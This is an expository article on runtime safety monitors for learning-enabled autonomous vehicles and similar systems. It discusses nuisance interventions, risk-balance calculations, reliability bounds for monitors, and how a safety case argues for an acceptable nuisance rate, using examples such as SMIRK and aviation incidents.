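Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose checking during operation whether the assumptions behind an earlier safety proof still hold. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles, using sonar and three learned components. Engineers had proved the design safe on a mathematical model, but the proof depended on assumptions such as these:

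| Label | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A1 | The vehicle is in one of the states that the proof covered |
| A2 | The vehicle moves as the model predicts |
| A3 | The error in the measured distance to an obstacle is within a limit |
| A4 | The errors in distance and heading relative to the pipeline are within limits |
| A5 | The detector misses no obstacles |
| A6 | The detector reports no obstacles that are not there |

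For each assumption, engineers ask when its violation could lead to an accident. The proof needs all six assumptions except A3 and A6 if the vehicle has detected no obstacle, and all except A5 if it has detected one. (The formula in the paper swaps A5 and A6, which contradicts the paper's own explanation.) A separate monitor then estimates the probability that each relevant assumption holds, for example by checking whether the vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts.

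Combining these probabilities takes care, because one cause can break several assumptions. Murky water can make the detector miss obstacles, invent them and misjudge their distance, so engineers can't simply multiply. A cautious lower limit is still available:

$$P(\text{all hold}) \ge 1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i)$$

If each of the six assumptions holds with a probability of 99%, all six hold together with a probability of at least 94%. Leaving out the two irrelevant ones raises this lower bound to 96%.

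This approach detects a violated assumption even if nobody foresaw the cause, but only if the assumption is on the list. It also creates a new source of nuisance interventions. Ruchkin and colleagues stress that a violated assumption does not necessarily mean danger, so a vehicle that stopped whenever confidence fell would often stop unnecessarily. They leave open how the vehicle should respond. Their paper presents a plan without test results, so the number of unnecessary stops the approach would cause is unknown.

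Engineers could apply the same idea to the rate of demands, which would also reveal a policy that had begun to rely on its monitor. Suppose the analysis of the example car assumes one demand in 10,000 hours. A fleet of 100 cars driving ten hours a day covers 30,000 hours in a month and should meet about three demands. If the assumed rate still held, ten or more demands would occur in only about one month in 900, so a count of ten would be strong evidence that the rate had risen. But to get that count, the engineers would have to distinguish the ten needed interventions from about 1,080 nuisance interventions that month.

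## How a safety case justifies a nuisance rate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. No standard or vehicle rule sets a maximum nuisance rate, so a company has to defend its own figure there. For the example car, the argument has four premises:

1. The monitor catches enough demands.
2. Its nuisance interventions cause little enough harm.
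3. The total remaining risk is acceptable.
4. The figures hold throughout the operational design domain and after software updates.

### A worked risk balance

The monitor reduces risk only if it prevents more crashes than it causes:

$$d\,c\,h > n\,k$$

Here $d$ is the number of demands per hour, $c$ is the share of demands the monitor catches, and $h$ is the share of uncaught demands that end in a crash. The calculation ignores the lesser harm from the other uncaught demands. The nuisance rate per hour is $n$, and $k$ is the share of nuisance interventions that cause a crash. The values below are illustrative, and the comparison assumes that all crashes are equally severe.

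| | Original controller | Controller improved a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Demands per hour, $d$ | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Share caught, $c$ | 99% | 99% |
| Uncaught demands that end in a crash, $h$ | 50% | 50% |
| **Crashes prevented per hour** | **0.00005** | **0.0000005** |
| Nuisance interventions per hour, $n$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Share that cause a crash, $k$ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Crashes caused per hour** | **0.00001** | **0.00001** |
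| **Break-even nuisance rate** | **1 in 20 hours** | **1 in 2,000 hours** |

With the original controller, the monitor prevents about five crashes for each one it causes. If the controller improves and the monitor stays the same, the monitor causes about twenty crashes for each one it prevents. The car with the improved controller would crash once in 2 million hours without the monitor and once in 100,000 hours with it.

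Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even nuisance rate in the last row:

$$n^* = \frac{d\,c\,h}{k}$$

RESCUE's break-even formula for robot arms makes the same kind of comparison in units of resets. If the crashes the monitor prevents are ten times as harmful as those it causes, the break-even rate is ten times higher. Even that higher limit, one unnecessary intervention every 200 hours, would not justify the unchanged monitor on the improved car, which makes one every 100 hours.

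The least certain value is $k$. The Virginia Tech truck study rules out only values above about 1.1%. At 1.1%, the monitor would cause twice as many crashes as it prevents, even with the original controller. Supporting a $k$ of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 nuisance interventions without a crash, or 300,000 hours of driving at this rate. Most of the evidence before release would therefore have to come from simulation and track tests.

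### Does the monitor catch enough demands?

An assessor can object that the 99% figure comes from staged obstacles, whereas the car will meet demands that its own policy creates. Terrosi and colleagues showed how far coverage can fall when the policy changes. Engineers can respond by testing the monitor on the policy's own failures. About 300 such demands without a miss would support the 99% figure, but the original car would need 3 million hours on the road to meet that many, so most would have to come from simulation.

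A proof could replace some of this testing. Engineers can't calculate the chance that two complex programs both fail by multiplying their failure probabilities, because a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) avoid this problem with a component that is "possibly perfect", meaning simple enough that it may never fail dangerously. The uncertainty is then whether it contains any dangerous fault.

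The idea came from the protection systems at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code and had to miss no more than one demand in 1,000. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor. Whether the simple system has a fault does not vary from demand to demand, so a failure of the main system on one demand gives no information about it, provided the two probabilities are known. Engineers can therefore multiply them:

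$$P(\text{both miss a demand}) \le C + P_A\,P_B$$

$P_A$ is the probability that the main system misses a demand, and $P_B$ is the probability that the simple system is imperfect. $C$ covers causes that affect both systems, such as a mistaken safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby consider 0.001 plausible for $P_A$, 0.01 for $P_B$ and 0.00001 for $C$. These values give a bound of about one missed demand in 50,000. Half of that comes from the common causes, so a better proof of the simple system would at most halve the bound.

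For a monitor over a working controller, the bound becomes a rate:

$$\text{missed interventions per hour} \le M_1 + F_A\,P_{B1}$$

$F_A$ is the rate at which the controller violates the safety requirement, $P_{B1}$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a violation, and $M_1$ covers shared parts such as sensors. Littlewood and Rushby call 0.001 a relatively modest claim for $P_{B1}$. If the example controller violates the requirement 0.0001 times an hour, the bound is one missed intervention in 10 million hours, plus $M_1$. At the same rate, a monitor that catches 99% of violations misses one in a million hours.

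To support a small $P_{B1}$, engineers need a formal specification that captures the safety requirement, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without a failure. They can also generate the monitor automatically from the specification. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim that $P_{B1}$ is small. The monitor then gets no credit, because the formula assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every violation. The lidar monitor in the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues would get no credit either, because it missed many potential crashes.

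Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the condition to "quasi-perfect", meaning a failure probability so small that it is practically equivalent to perfection. A monitor that relies on a neural network to recognise pedestrians still falls far short of this.

A safety case can use measured error rates for monitors with known errors. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes a model by Kaczmarek (2026, *Neurocomputing*) as the strongest existing guarantee for an imperfect monitor. The model treats the monitor as a sensor with measured missed-alarm and false-alarm rates and a distribution of delays. It uses these to derive an upper limit on the probability of failure over a fixed period.

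The delays matter because an alarm that comes too late is a missed intervention. Suppose the car's monitor raises an alarm in 99.5% of demands, but 2% of those alarms come too late to stop the car. The monitor then misses 2.5% of demands, five times the 0.5% that the alarm rate alone suggests. Al-Eryani notes that tuning for fewer false alarms also reduces the time left to intervene, since the monitor has to wait until the system is closer to danger.

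### Do nuisance interventions cause little enough harm?

Littlewood and Rushby treat unneeded interventions separately, with a bound of their own:

$$\text{nuisance interventions per hour} \le M_2 + F_{B2}\,P_{B2}$$

$P_{B2}$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it intervene wrongly, $F_{B2}$ is how often it would do so if it had such a fault, and $M_2$ covers shared parts. A monitor can avoid all nuisance interventions by never intervening, or catch every demand by always intervening, so being perfect in one respect doesn't make it perfect in the other.

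The two bounds need different evidence. The bound on missed interventions is low partly because the controller rarely fails, but a nuisance intervention can happen in any hour, with or without a demand. Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask for a much stronger claim about $P_{B2}$, such as one in a million, unless an unneeded intervention does little harm. Realistic tests without a failure could show that $F_{B2}$ is around 0.001, and then a $P_{B2}$ of about 0.001 might be enough. They then multiply each bound by the loss from that kind of failure and add the results, much as in the risk balance above.

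A proof that the monitor follows its specification does not help if the specification is a poor guide to danger. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor checked the data on one of the aircraft's buses (shared data links), and its designers had assumed that a roll rate above 40 degrees a second meant the bus had failed. The stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset a working bus.

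Littlewood and Rushby stress that this monitor did not fail, because it did exactly what its designers had specified. A rule may match the event it is meant to detect better in some cases than in others, so they say engineers should measure that match as a reliability rather than claim it is perfect. Likewise, faultless software in the car that brakes for every strong radar reflection will still brake for steel plates. Most of the example monitor's nuisance interventions are probably of this kind, and the bound does not include them, so engineers have to add them to the safety case as a measured rate.

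*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) takes a step towards proving that a monitor has no such errors. A monitor counts as correct if it raises an alarm for every unsafe sequence of observations and for no safe one, up to a fixed number of steps. The method checks this against a probabilistic model of the system, so if the model contains no steel plates, the proof doesn't cover them.

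Designers who suppress nuisance alarms can also suppress real ones. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 lost power in two engines over Europe because their tanks had run empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit's low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this was probably to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between tanks instead, which would have given an earlier warning and seems unlikely to cause many false alarms.

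A better rule cannot always remove the conflict. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for two situations that look similar to the sensors but need different decisions, such as a harmless shadow and a real obstacle:

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability that the monitor lets the vehicle drive on when the obstacle is real, and $\beta$ is the probability that it intervenes when there is only a shadow. $\delta$ measures how well the sensor readings distinguish the two, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If $\delta$ is 0.3 and the company allows an $\alpha$ of 1%, the monitor must intervene for at least 69% of such shadows. To get both error probabilities down to 1%, the company needs sensors with a $\delta$ of at least 0.98.

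An assessor can use this limit to test an ambitious claim, because no threshold or software can do better with the same sensor data. The designers can still exclude roads with such shadows from the operational design domain, or find a response that is safe in both situations, perhaps slowing gently at first.

Someone who deliberately triggers the monitor can invalidate any measured nuisance rate. Al-Eryani studies learned controllers for mobile phone networks, where monitors depend partly on reports from handsets. An attacker can create poor conditions that a handset then reports accurately, without falsifying any report. A monitor that assumes the worst state consistent with its readings can keep the network safe, but the attacker can still force a switch to the backup controller by pushing the network close enough to its limits. In the network Al-Eryani analysed, adding three trustworthy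 counters let the monitor tolerate six corrupted measurements instead of two.

The equivalent for a driverless car is a person who steps towards the kerb to make it brake. The company can't assign a fixed rate to this behaviour, so the safety case has to set a limit on the harm from each braking event instead.

### Is the total risk acceptable?

A positive risk balance compares the car with human drivers. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government concluded that licensing automated driving was justifiable only if it promised less harm than human driving. The principle "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), from British safety law, instead requires the company to reduce the risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

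A car can satisfy one of the two principles and fail the other. Suppose human drivers crash once in 50,000 hours. The car with the improved controller and the unchanged monitor crashes once in 100,000 hours, so it has a positive risk balance. But the monitor causes nearly all of those crashes, and the car would fail under ALARP because the company could cheaply prevent most of them by making the monitor less sensitive.

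ALARP can also require changes even when the monitor already does more good than harm. Suppose a rear-facing radar lets the car brake more gently when someone is close behind, and this cuts the crashes that the monitor causes from 0.00001 to 0.000002 an hour. Over 10,000 hours of driving, each radar would prevent an average of 0.08 crashes. If a crash does $50,000 of harm, the benefit is $4,000, so the company would have to fit a radar that costs $300.

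Removing the monitor from the improved car looks even better, but only if the controller is as good as the company believes. With the values in the table, keeping the monitor unchanged leads to fewer expected crashes than removing it only if there is more than about a 19% chance that the controller has not improved at all. A company might reasonably be that unsure just after an update, because it takes about 3 million hours without a demand to support a rate of one demand per million hours. A less sensitive monitor would be better than either keeping the monitor unchanged or removing it, if it still caught most demands.

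A crash total also doesn't show who is harmed. The monitor may protect passengers and pedestrians while putting motorcyclists behind the car at greater risk, and those motorcyclists never agreed to that trade-off. A company can answer this objection by setting a separate limit on harm from nuisance interventions, as in the ISO 21448 example, and meeting both that limit and the one on total risk.

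### Can the company retrain the controller freely?

Wan and colleagues argue that the safety case can rest on the monitor, so a company may retrain or replace the controller without a new safety argument. They prove that, under three main conditions, the probability of violating a safety requirement has an upper limit that holds for every controller, even a malicious one.

First, the monitor must certify a whole set of commands as safe, instead of testing each proposal separately. Second, the controller must have no other route to the actuators. Third, the engineers must show at design time that the certified commands and the backup controller keep the system safe, whatever the controller proposes and whenever the backup takes over.

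Many systems break the first condition. Some learned policies generate several possible commands and submit another when the monitor rejects one. If the monitor wrongly accepts each unsafe command with probability $\alpha$, and its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of $k$ unsafe commands is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^k$$

At an $\alpha$ of 5%, the chance of at least one monitor error is 40% over ten attempts and 92% over fifty. An update that lets the policy try fifty commands instead of ten would make the car much more dangerous, although the monitor's measured error rate would still be 5%. Repeated attempts are enough to find the monitor's errors, even if the policy is not malicious.

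The remedy is to calculate the set of safe commands before considering any proposal. The braking monitor in the first example does something close to this. For a given speed and distance, its formula fixes the highest acceleration that still lets the car stop, and more proposals can't change that limit. The remaining statistical risk is that the measured speed or distance is wrong. Engineers have to control this risk for all measurements together. If a monitor depends on 13 independent quantities, each within its stated range 95% of the time, all 13 are within range only 51% of the time.

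The second condition also rules out some ways to reduce nuisance interventions, such as having the monitor skip its check when the policy reports high confidence. The monitor would never check a retrained policy that always reported high confidence.

The third condition, that the backup must remain safe however often the controller triggers it, is the hardest to meet on a road. Full braking in traffic does not meet it if the safety requirement includes rear-end crashes. If the requirement covers only frontal crashes, the proof may apply, but it leaves out the harm from nuisance interventions.

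Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the controller still determines how often the backup takes over. They treat this as a performance issue, but in a car it also affects safety. Their result can therefore support the claim that a retrained policy will not cause more missed interventions, but not the claim that nuisance interventions will stay rare or harmless. The paper is still a draft and contains proofs but no experiments.

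This is consistent with what Terrosi and colleagues found, because their monitor missed many demands and so did not meet the conditions. A company whose monitor does meet them can keep its proof after retraining, but it still has to remeasure the demand rate, the nuisance rate and the harm from each nuisance intervention.

New conditions can invalidate measured figures even when the software stays the same. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes this risk in its limit on the probability that a monitor misses a fault:

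$$P(\text{miss}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{N+1} + \text{TV}$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is the target the engineers chose, $N$ is the number of calibration examples, and TV (total variation distance) measures how much the conditions in use differ from those in calibration. With a target of 1% and 99 examples, the limit is 2% if the conditions have not changed. A TV of 0.05 raises it to 7%. More calibration examples reduce only the middle term, and engineers can seldom measure the TV before the car has met the new conditions.

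A company can reduce the problem by giving evidence for each set of conditions separately. Salvi and colleagues do this for a camera system in a safety case that links errors in single images to the safety of the car. They group images by conditions such as weather and time of day, calculate each group's error rate and add a margin for sampling error. For example, if the camera system makes errors on 2% of 400 images, the margin at 95% confidence is about 1.4 percentage points, so the safety case would use 3.4%.

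Their formula is unreliable for small groups with few errors. With no errors in 400 images, it gives a margin of zero, whereas the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75%. The monitor that Salvi and colleagues propose can also keep learning after engineers retrain the camera system. This is convenient, but an update can then change both the learned component and its monitor.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

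Companies rarely publish complete safety cases, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, a research system that performs emergency braking for pedestrians in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second learned component then checks whether the image resembles the training data. If it doesn't, SMIRK does not brake.

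Unlike the other monitors described here, this one prevents braking instead of causing it. It reduces nuisance interventions for unfamiliar objects but may also reject a real pedestrian who looks unusual. SMIRK assists a human driver, who can still brake in that case, but a driverless car would need another safeguard.

The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe. Engineers start with the safety requirements for the whole system, derive requirements for the learned component, and then collect evidence about its data, training and testing. One of SMIRK's requirements limits false detections to 0.1% per image within 80 m. At ten images a second, that would allow 36 false detections an hour if the network ran continuously. The network runs only after a radar detection, so the number should be far lower. Calculating a nuisance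 rate requires knowing how often the radar detects something.

SMIRK shows that a team can connect a requirement on unneeded braking to evidence about a learned component and publish the whole argument for others to check. Its evidence comes from a narrow set of simulated conditions, so it does not support a claim about the nuisance rate on public roads.

### Indicators that the claimed rate is wrong

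Once the cars are on the road, the company can compare their records with the figures in the safety case. The table shows what the company should expect from 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day, based on the original values in the risk balance.

| Claim in the safety case | What the company counts | Expected in a week (7,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance rate | All interventions | About 71 |
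| Demand rate | Needed interventions | 0.7 |
| Share of demands caught | Demands on which the monitor did not act in time | 0.007 |
| Harm from nuisance interventions | Crashes that followed one | 0.07 |

The claimed nuisance rate is the easiest claim to check because about 99% of the interventions in this example are unneeded, so the company can use the total count without labelling each event. If the claimed rate is right, the company should see 100 or more interventions in a week less than once in 1,000 weeks. If the true rate is twice as high, it will see more than 100 in almost every week.

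Crashes are too rare to serve as an early warning. The fleet should have fewer than four a year after nuisance interventions, and even a rate several times higher could take months to recognise. A rear-facing sensor would provide evidence sooner by recording how close the following vehicle came and how hard it braked. Engineers can compare these records with the traffic model behind their value of $k$. If following vehicles come closer than the model predicts, $k$ is probably too low.

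An unusually low count of needed interventions can matter too. If the controller improves a hundredfold, the fleet's needed interventions fall from about 36 a year to about one every three years, while total interventions hardly change. A company that watched only for increases would see nothing wrong, although the monitor would now cause far more crashes than it prevents. The safety case should therefore set both upper and lower limits for needed interventions, and require the company to recalculate the break-even nuisance rate when the count falls below the lower limit.
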